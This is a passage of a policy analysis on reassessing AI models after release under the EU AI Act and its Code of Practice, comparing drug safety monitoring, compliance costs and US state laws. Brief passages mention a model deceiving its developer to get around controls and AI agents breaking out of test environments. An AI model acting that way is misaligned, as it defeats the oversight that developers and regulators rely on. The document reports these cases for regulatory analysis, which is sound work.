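Brundage notes in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that most of the relevant companies had already made voluntary commitments to assess and reduce major risks. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports even go beyond the Code in some respects. So it is too strong to say that companies would do nothing without a requirement. But the requirement is meant for companies that don't already do this work, and it adds little beyond paperwork for those that do.

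### What the history of medicines shows

Regulators have monitored medicines after approval for decades, and they keep finding new dangers. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017, abstract in katheride's *Hot Topics*) followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 (32.0%) had at least one new safety event.

The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a US drug label), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. Although a third of the new drugs had at least one of these events, only about 1.4% left the market for safety reasons. For the other affected drugs, doctors learned something that could change which patients they gave the drug to or what they watched for.

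Some figures are higher because they include more kinds of event. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69.2%) had a later safety action. Most of these actions were ordinary new label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would meet their narrower definition. Over a longer period, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

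Medicines are most comparable to AI models in the gap between small tests and wide use. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) found that a typical new medicine had been tested on 1,708 people before the EU approved it, not counting medicines for rare diseases. If none of them suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 570, by the same 3/n rule that applies to tests of AI models. Among a million patients, that would be more than 1,700 cases. Trials are also short. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals last six months or less.

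Harms that also have other causes are even harder to find. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone appeared to raise the odds of a heart attack by 43%, adding roughly 15 heart attacks per 10,000 patients to the usual 36 or so. That is far too few for a doctor to notice among patients who already have a high risk of heart disease. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would have needed about 60,000 people to detect the difference reliably. Researchers found it by combining many studies after the drug was approved, and European regulators then suspended the drug.

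The ten extra deaths in the earlier example of an app that gives advice on chest pain would be hidden in the same way. Duijnhoven and colleagues warn that voluntary reports from doctors and patients can reveal rare side effects but usually miss increases in common illnesses that take a long time to develop. Incident reports about AI probably have the same weakness.

The comparison with drugs also fails because models can change after release. A pill sold ten years after approval contains the same active ingredient as the first one, so every year of use adds to what regulators know about it. A provider may change a model every few weeks, and evidence about the old version then loses some of its value. These changes make reassessment more necessary for models, but they also make each round less informative.

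Drug regulators can count harm much more easily than AI regulators can. They know roughly how many people take a drug, they can compare those people with similar patients who don't, and doctors have no reason to hide a side effect. People who misuse AI often try not to be found. Weidinger and colleagues add that developers deliberately leave the purpose of a generative AI system open, which makes it hard even to decide what to measure.

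Harm from a drug usually reaches one patient at a time, so studying the early cases can protect many more patients later. Harm from a model can follow the same pattern, as when criminals repeat a fraud, but it can also come from a single large attack.

*Beyond Training* (2026) regards drug surveillance as the right model for monitoring what deployed AI systems can do, because such surveillance examines "the deployed system as actually used". The paper also points out that regulators can run the reporting system themselves. In the US and EU, a doctor can report a side effect to the authorities without going through the manufacturer. A similar channel for AI would be useful when the provider or its customer has a reason not to report a problem.

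### What a reassessment is worth

A simple calculation shows when a reassessment is worth doing. Let p be the chance that the risk has risen without anyone noticing, d the chance that the reassessment detects this, a the share of the harm that the provider can still prevent, and L the total loss if nobody acts. The reassessment is worth its cost C if:

p × d × a × L > C

With p = 5%, d = 50%, a = 40% and L = €500 million, the left side is €5 million, so a reassessment that costs less than this is worth doing. These values are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of them for a real model.

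The same formula shows why a provider might not reassess a model voluntarily. If the provider would bear only 10% of the loss, the reassessment is worth €500,000 to it. Any reassessment that costs between €500,000 and €5 million would benefit society but lose the provider money.

The formula multiplies the four values, so halving any one of them halves the result. When harm is sudden and irreversible, *a* matters most because it can fall almost to zero, at which point better detection helps very little.

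| Case | p | d | a | L | Most that the reassessment should cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 50% | 40% | €500 million | €5 million |
| Perfect detection | 5% | 100% | 40% | €500 million | €10 million |
| Sudden, irreversible harm | 5% | 50% | 2% | €500 million | €250,000 |
| The same harm with perfect detection | 5% | 100% | 2% | €500 million | €500,000 |
| Sudden, irreversible harm with 20 times the loss | 5% | 50% | 2% | €10 billion | €5 million |

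The last row matters because sudden harms are often also the largest, so even a small chance of preventing one can be worth as much as a good chance of preventing an ordinary crime.

The provider can also raise a by checking more often. Take a harm that happens all at once, so that a check prevents either all of it or none. The danger arises at a random moment between two checks, and the time until the attack varies randomly around an average (following an exponential distribution). If T is the time between checks and m the average time until the attack, the chance that the next check comes first is:

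a = (m / T) × (1 − e^(−T/m))

With checks every six months and an average of three months until the attack, a is about 43%. If the average is two weeks, a falls to about 8%. Monthly checks would raise these figures to about 85% and 43%.

This assumes the provider can assess the model and respond immediately, but a full assessment takes weeks. For fast-moving dangers, frequent automated tests may therefore be more useful than a thorough assessment twice a year, even if each test is less likely to detect the problem.

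The formula leaves out some costs and benefits. One cost is that a reassessment can raise a false alarm. If it did so for 5% of the models whose risk had not risen, and each false alarm cost users and the provider €20 million in lost service, the expected cost would be nearly €1 million. But the results may also improve the assessment of the provider's next model, and a provider that expects to reassess may be more careful from the start.

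### Does it come too late, and excuse weak testing?

Evidence from medicines gives critics of monitoring a strong argument. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* quotes Downing pointing out that many patients take these drugs before the risks become clear. If problems with AI models took as long to appear, most of the models would have few users left by then.

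Monitoring can be much faster for AI, because a provider with access to its logs can search millions of conversations in a day. But speed does not help if the harm is already done when the provider first learns of it. Weidinger and colleagues, who support monitoring, agree that detecting a risk before release allows more complete and cheaper safeguards.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, makes a more radical objection in its *GPAI Code of Practice*. It regards all systemic risk as unacceptable and objects to commercial companies deciding how much of it to accept. It wants providers to explain what public benefit justifies releasing a model despite the risk.

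That request is reasonable, but the rest of the position is hard to apply. The most capable models all carry some systemic risk, so treating any such risk as unacceptable would keep them all off the market, including those whose safeguards work well. ALLAI is also wrong that the Code requires no report on a specific model before deployment. Commitment 7 requires one, and ALLAI's own summary describes it. ALLAI's concern about who decides on release is better founded. Nobody outside the company has to approve a model before release, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's permission. A mistake before release is therefore more likely to reach the public.

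A related worry is that the promise of later checks will weaken the earlier ones. Something like this has happened with medicines. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* reports that the FDA has come to rely more on evidence gathered after approval, while companies have used fast approval routes more, which often require fewer and shorter trials. Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events. However, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of others, so speed alone does not explain the difference, and the quality of the evidence may matter more.

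Evidence due after approval does not always arrive on time. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* raises doubts about how well the FDA can make companies finish required studies. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports on 52 studies that the FDA required to confirm that fast-tracked treatments worked. By January 2024, companies had fulfilled 26 of the requirements, five studies were behind schedule and seven had not started. The FDA had dropped six more because the studies were no longer feasible or useful. These figures show that a legal duty to gather evidence after approval can go unmet for years, though they cover only studies of whether treatments worked and so don't show how well companies investigate safety.

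The Code partly protects against this problem, because a provider cannot postpone the full assessment or the safety margin by promising to monitor the model. The AI Office would weaken that protection if it accepted a smaller margin because the provider planned to monitor the model. Some flexibility seems sensible for harm that the provider can stop and repair, such as bad tax advice from a chatbot, but it would be a serious mistake for a large cyber-attack or a biological weapon.

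### Is the science good enough?

Tests of AI models are still unreliable, and Ziosi and colleagues explain why this matters for decisions about risk. Small differences in wording can change a score. Most tests examine a model on its own, while harm often involves several systems and people. Tests also measure what a model can do, which is only part of the risk, and there is little guidance on how to estimate risk from those results. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

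If the tests are this poor, a regular report could make a dangerous model look safe. With the illustrative values above, the chance that the risk has risen unnoticed is 5% before the reassessment. Because the reassessment misses half of such cases, the chance is still about 2.6% (0.025 / 0.975) after a clean result. This reduction is useful, but it falls far short of proving that the model is safe.

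False assurance does harm only if people act on it. A provider might respond to a clean report by opening the model to more users or removing a safeguard, which would increase the loss in the cases that the reassessment missed. With the same values, a 40% increase in that loss would cancel the whole benefit of the reassessment (0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.4), and a larger increase would make it worse than no reassessment.

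Weidinger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same weaknesses, arguing that measurement improves through use, as it did with thermometers, whose conflicting readings led scientists to build better ones. If a model's code passes every test before release but programmers keep misunderstanding it, developers can discover this only by looking at real use. They can then add a test of how readable the code is.

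This reply is a convincing reason to collect evidence, but not to treat the results as reliable. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* takes a sensible middle position. It welcomes the Code's rules on monitoring and incident reports, admits that good practice is still developing, and asks for more detailed guidance as knowledge improves. In the meantime, a report that gives the chance that the tests missed something would mislead readers less than one that only lists the tests a model passed.

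### Is the cost out of proportion?

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary widely. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 and up to 17% of development costs, and argues that such costs encourage companies to look for ways around the rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts the cost for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each model.

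These percentages disagree mainly because they describe different products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives the 17% as a share of the cost of an AI system, meaning a finished application, which can be cheap to build. A bill of €400,000 is 17% of a €2.4 million project but less than 0.2% of the €234 million that The Future Society estimated for a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The 17% figure is therefore not a sound basis for arguments about the most capable models.

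The Future Society broke its own estimate into parts, from which the totals below follow.

| Training compute (operations) | Internal tests | External tests | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | about €1.0 million | 0.42% |
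| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The estimate assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months. It is three years old, applies to an earlier text of the Act and excludes monitoring after release. The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure, although it says its assumptions were conservative. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which warns that AI laws could cost billions of dollars, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable".

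With those reservations, repeating both sets of tests for a model at the threshold would cost roughly €620,000, or €1.2 million a year if the provider did it every six months. That is about 0.5% of the original investment. A single reassessment would cost far less than the €5 million limit in the first row of the earlier table, but well over the €250,000 limit for sudden, irreversible harm with the same loss. So even a fairly cheap reassessment can be poor value if the provider can do almost nothing with the result.

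Brundage took a similar view of the burden. He thought a big company already taking reasonable care would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the second draft. He made an exception for a proposed target under which a company would have to spend at least 75% as much engineering time on bringing out a model's full abilities as on its largest non-safety project. This could have forced a company to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut other work. The final Code contains no such target.

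Smaller firms have a better case against required assessment, because much of the cost is fixed. The Future Society estimates that the burden, relative to investment, is about 19 times as heavy for a €61 million model as for a €2 billion one. The drafters did not expect this to matter much. In a statement published with the European Commission's safety chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only about five to 15 providers would be covered. But Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, counted about 33 models above the computing threshold in July 2025, and the chairs cited estimates that the number could reach hundreds within a few years.

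Raising the threshold would deal with most of this problem, because a model far behind the best ones rarely needs the same scrutiny. Exempting small firms would be a worse solution, because a powerful model is no safer when a small company builds it. Brundage criticised the second draft for expecting larger companies to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research and small ones none, regardless of how dangerous their models were.

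The final Code mostly reduces paperwork. Small and medium-sized firms can include less detail in their Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring. This is better than reducing testing, because thorough tests protect the public more than long reports do.

### Will the reports bury the regulator?

A requirement to assess models after release can also fail because nobody reads the assessments. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks how the AI Office will allocate its scarce resources, and argues that the AI Act works in practice only if the authorities can focus on a small group of leading models.

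A rough estimate supports this concern. If 15 providers each had two models that needed an updated report every six months, the AI Office would receive 60 reports a year. If each report took one person six weeks to read, the office would need about eight full-time readers, which is manageable for an evaluation unit of 36. If 200 models needed such reports, it would need about 55 readers. The chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, but much of the benefit would be lost if the new staff spent their time on reports about unremarkable models.

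Brundage complained that companies already publish long "system cards" on their models and might have to rewrite the same information in a slightly different form for the EU. He feared this would give safety work a bad name inside companies and distract staff from real dangers. He suggested letting public documents count towards compliance, keeping the Code under 50 pages and sending outside assessors into companies as "employees for a week" to replace some of the paperwork.

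The final Code addresses part of this complaint by letting a provider refer to reports it has already given the AI Office and cover closely related models in a single Model Report. The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluations, which are similar to Brundage's idea of visiting assessors.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that no amount of human effort will keep up with future AI systems, and that software will have to do much of the checking. Software could easily confirm that a report is complete and on time, or find every score that has changed since the last version. It would be much less useful for judging whether a company's argument about an unfamiliar risk makes sense, so the AI Office should save its experts for that.

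Deciding which reports to read first may help more than automation. *The Watchtower Imperative* describes a scheme that escalates findings based much more on their severity than on the number of incidents. A single case in which a model controlled something important and nobody could trace its actions would get attention before thousands of minor complaints. The AI Office could sort reports in the same way, but it would often depend on the provider's own description of a finding's severity. Reading a few low-ranked reports at random would discourage providers from understating severity.

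## Voluntary commitment or legal duty

A law could require every provider to reassess its models after release, or companies could commit to doing so by signing a voluntary code. The EU uses both approaches. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out general duties, and the Code contains nearly all the detail.

This arrangement came out of a dispute late in the negotiations on the Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for the models underlying AI applications and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The European Parliament wanted the law itself to impose duties. The final Act combined the two approaches.

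### What a signature changes

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. In its FAQ on signing, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, so they know in advance what the AI Office will look for. Signing may also reduce a fine. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the AI Office will consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount, and that the company's records may help it defend against claims for damages.

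Signatories also had a year of leniency, in which the AI Office treated incomplete compliance as good faith. That ended on 2 August 2026.

Samwald and colleagues state at the start of the safety chapter that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company complies with the AI Act. A company could therefore follow every measure and still infringe Article 55 of the Act, for instance if the Code's methods were plainly inadequate for an unusual model. The Commission would find this hard to argue, because it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, declared the Code adequate in August 2025.

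A company that does not sign has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares those measures with the Code's. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for access to their models and for information, including questions about every modification over a model's life.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not punishable in itself, because the Commission can fine a company only under the Act. Suppose the company behind Heron misses the six-month update due on 27 October 2027. The Commission cannot fine it for missing that date, but it can ask what the company has done since April. If the company has not assessed Heron's risks in that time, the Commission can pursue that failure under Article 55. If the company did the assessment but did not send the report, there may be no infringement.

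### Which duties come from the Act

| Duty after release | What Article 55 requires of every provider | What only the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the risk | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's use | Trigger points, new assessments after material changes, six-month updates for the most capable models |
| Report serious incidents | Track, document and report them "without undue delay" | First reports within 2 to 15 days, then updates every four weeks |
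| Test the model | Evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Outside evaluators in the full assessment |
| Monitor the model in use | No separate duty | Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 |
| Let outsiders study the model | No duty | Free access for an "adequate number" of independent evaluators |

A provider that has not signed the Code must still reassess its model and report incidents. It has no fixed deadline for reporting a serious incident, but it must do so "without undue delay". If it took three weeks, it would have to show that this met the standard, even though signatories have at most 15 days.

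Monitoring is less clearly a legal duty. Article 55 does not mention it, but a provider can hardly track incidents or assess the risk from a model's use without some form of it. Article 53 also requires providers to keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date and to give it to the AI Office on request. A non-signatory must therefore keep its documentation current after release, though it need not submit updates unless asked.

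Neither article provides a comparable basis for giving evaluators free access. If a company withdrew from the Code, this is the duty that would most clearly end.

### Does the Code go further than the Act?

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports. He also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

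In a Q&A last updated in July 2026, the European Commission says that the Code creates no new obligations and does not extend existing ones. This is formally correct, since nobody has to sign, but it leaves open whether the Code's measures are a fair reading of Article 55.

The drafters relied on two recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. Under Recital 114, providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, for example through post-market monitoring. Recital 115 covers the reporting of serious incidents and calls for cybersecurity over the same period. Together with the word "use" in Article 55, the recitals are convincing evidence that the Act covers more than assessment before release.

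The two recitals are a much weaker answer to Meta's claim on the details, because neither mentions six months or free access. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the article lacks. Meta's claim is therefore a reasonable objection to compulsory access for outsiders, though a poor one to continuous assessment.

Treating the Code as one sufficient way to comply with Article 55, among several, resolves an apparent dilemma in the Commission's position. If the Code only explains what Article 55 already requires, a company that skips a six-month update has broken the law, but if skipping it is lawful, the Code requires more than the Act. When the Code is treated as one method among several, a provider that ran thorough automated tests every week, and repeated the full assessment whenever a score changed, might satisfy Article 55 without any six-month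 update. Samwald and colleagues allow for this even among signatories, saying that alternative methods with equal or better safety results deserve recognition.

The practical importance of Meta's complaint depends on how willing the AI Office is to accept such alternatives. A company that refused to sign the Code may still be measured against it. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers from the first requests for information that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise describes the Code as informing how the Commission judges non-signatories.

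Some of this is unavoidable, because a regulator needs something to compare an unfamiliar method with. But Latham & Watkins point out that holding non-signatories to the Code's specific requirements would undermine its voluntary nature. Whether the Code is voluntary in practice will become clearer when the Commission has to decide on a method that differs from the Code and may be just as safe.

### Five ways to make the commitments binding

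| Route | Whom it would bind | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission approval of the Code | Possibly every provider | Removed from the Act in July 2026 |
| Common rules set by the Commission | Every provider | Available only if the Code is found inadequate |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody, but following it creates a presumption of compliance | None published for general-purpose models |
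| Amendment of the Act | Every provider | Articles 53 and 55 unchanged by the 2026 amendment |
| Binding commitments from one company | That company | Available since August 2026 |

Approval was once the shortest route, because the text already existed. The old Article 56(6), reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, let the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision supervised by the member states. Approval would have given the Code "a general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act never defined. Approval might have made the Code the only accepted way to comply, or it might have left the Code optional but given it more official standing.

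The Commission never used this power and no longer has it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the paragraph that granted it with one under which the Commission only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Latham & Watkins wrote in 2025 that the Code's endorsement had already given it general validity, but that endorsement was an adequacy assessment, a separate step from granting general validity.

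The Commission can set common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. It would first have to reverse its August 2025 judgement that the current code is adequate, leaving signatories without the code they rely on until something replaced it. The power is therefore most useful as a threat, because it gives companies that want to keep a code they helped to shape a reason to make it work.

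A harmonised standard would give a provider more protection than the Code does, since the Commission would have to presume that a company following it complies. Following the standard would still be optional, and Gil Gasiola notes that European standards bodies can take years to produce one. The Code exists partly to fill the gap until then. The Omnibus requires a new request for standards, but only for high-risk AI systems.

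Only an amendment to the Act could write a six-month interval into Article 55. The Omnibus shows that the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted it less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026. They changed other parts of the Act but left Article 55 alone, although they did so before the Hugging Face breach became public. Even the campaigners whose open letter Uuk summarises asked in November for full enforcement of the existing rules, not for a stricter Article 55.

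The fifth route, which gets less attention, is Article 93. A company in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding by decision. If the current questions to OpenAI and Anthropic led to such talks, either company could promise, for example, to have outsiders inspect its test environments every quarter, and the Commission could then enforce that promise. The commitment would bind only that company, but it would be specific to a known problem and need no new legislation.

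### The laws in California and New York

Two American states have imposed legal duties by statute. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and place their heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | AI Act and Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
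|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessment | After material changes, and every six months for the most capable models (Code only) | Yearly review of the company's safety framework, and a new public report for each substantially modified model | Close to California's |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days (Code only) | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
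| Start | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The American fines are much smaller. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The state laws also require less reassessment. A company has to review its framework every year, but neither state requires it to retest an unchanged model by a fixed date.

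California is stricter in one respect, because it can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. If Heron's developer promised monthly tests and skipped three of them, the state's attorney general could sue for that alone. The Commission would have to show that skipping the tests also infringed Article 55.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most count only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. In the Heron example, the company would probably not have to report the theft of hospital records in California, but under the Code's broader reading it would have five days to do so.

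But a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if nobody was harmed, so it in effect sets a deadline for reporting one kind of near miss, which the Code does not do.

California also explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU is still debating how far its Act applies to models before their release.

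A statute may not last either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the future of both laws depends partly on the federal government.

### How fast the Code can change

The usual argument for a code is that its authors can keep up with the technology. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed in early 2025 that the EU revise the Code every quarter and let companies follow the previous version for one more quarter. No company could then work from rules more than six months old. He also wanted:

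- joint revision of the Code and the threshold for systemic risk, with new legislation if necessary;
- early notice of changes that the AI Office was considering;
- a secure address to which anyone could send comments; and
- a presumption in favour of simpler rules, for example by making the office justify certain rules again each year.

The EU chose a much slower pace. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. A review need not lead to a new text. Drafting the original took eleven months and ended more than two months after the legal deadline. If a revision took as long, the rules from July 2025 could still apply in mid-2028. The Commission's page on the Code still offers the July 2025 version, which the drafters wrote a year before agents broke out of test environments at two signatories.

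Quarterly revision has a drawback that Brundage does not discuss. Signatories have to sign each new version, so they could leave or bargain each time. If a company had a 3% chance of refusing each version, it would have about a 78% chance (0.97^8) of still being a signatory after two years, or eight quarterly revisions, compared with 97% after a single revision. The EU could avoid most of this risk by revising technical material, such as test methods, often and the commitments themselves rarely.

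Meanwhile, the European Commission is adapting the Code by interpreting it. In October 2026, it published a report on Commitment 8, which deals with responsibility for risk inside a company. The report analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

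Interpreting the Code through guidance is quick and needs no new signatures. Guidance may also carry more weight than it seems to, because signatories have accepted that the safety chapter "is to be interpreted in conjunction and in accordance with" the AI Office's guidance on the Act. It could settle how soon a provider must finish an update after a filter fails, since the Code's existing standard is a "reasonable" time. It could not easily add a deadline for reporting near misses, because there is no existing duty to report them.

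### Flexibility and its price

The drafting process is the best evidence that the Code is flexible. Participants sent in over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission, and some led the drafters to correct mistakes. For example, the drafters dropped the target for engineering time that Brundage criticised. If a legislature had put that target in a statute, it would have had to pass another statute to remove it.

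The same process also weakened the Code, most clearly on outside assessment. Lobbying does not explain all of this, since the drafters restored the six-month interval in the final version and Brundage thought the second draft had reduced both overreach and "under-reach". Unlike legislators, though, drafters who need companies to sign have a reason to avoid any rule that an important company would refuse.

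The freedom providers still have makes the AI Office's work harder. GovAI finds that providers' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that outsiders can see little of how providers monitor and respond to these risks after release. A common format would make the evaluations easier to compare, and guidance could supply one without a new law.

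Companies can withdraw from the Code at any time, and are most likely to want to when a commitment becomes burdensome, such as after a reassessment with a bad result. So far OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed, although the list of signatories is slightly shorter than it was in August 2025. The prospect of more questions from the Commission probably helps keep them there, but that incentive depends on how strong the Commission's enforcement is.

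Companies could not withdraw from a statute, and it would bind Meta on the same terms as its competitors. It would also save work for the small AI Office, which now has to judge whether a non-signatory's method is good enough before it can check whether the company followed it.

The objection that statutes become outdated is strongest for technical details. A law that named particular hacking tests would be out of date within a year or two. But a maximum interval between assessments, a duty to tell the regulator when a company decides no update is needed, and a deadline for reporting near misses would make as much sense in ten years as they do now, because they do not depend on the state of the technology.

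California's SB 53 is binding but does not prescribe methods. A company writes its own framework and can change it, but it must follow the current version and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The framework could still be weak, because California, like the Code, does not set an acceptable level of risk, but a company could not abandon a strong framework without disclosing the change. The EU could add a similar rule to Article 55 and leave the choice of tests to the Code. A provider that skipped the monthly tests it had promised would then be breaking the law, even if it had chosen its own methods.
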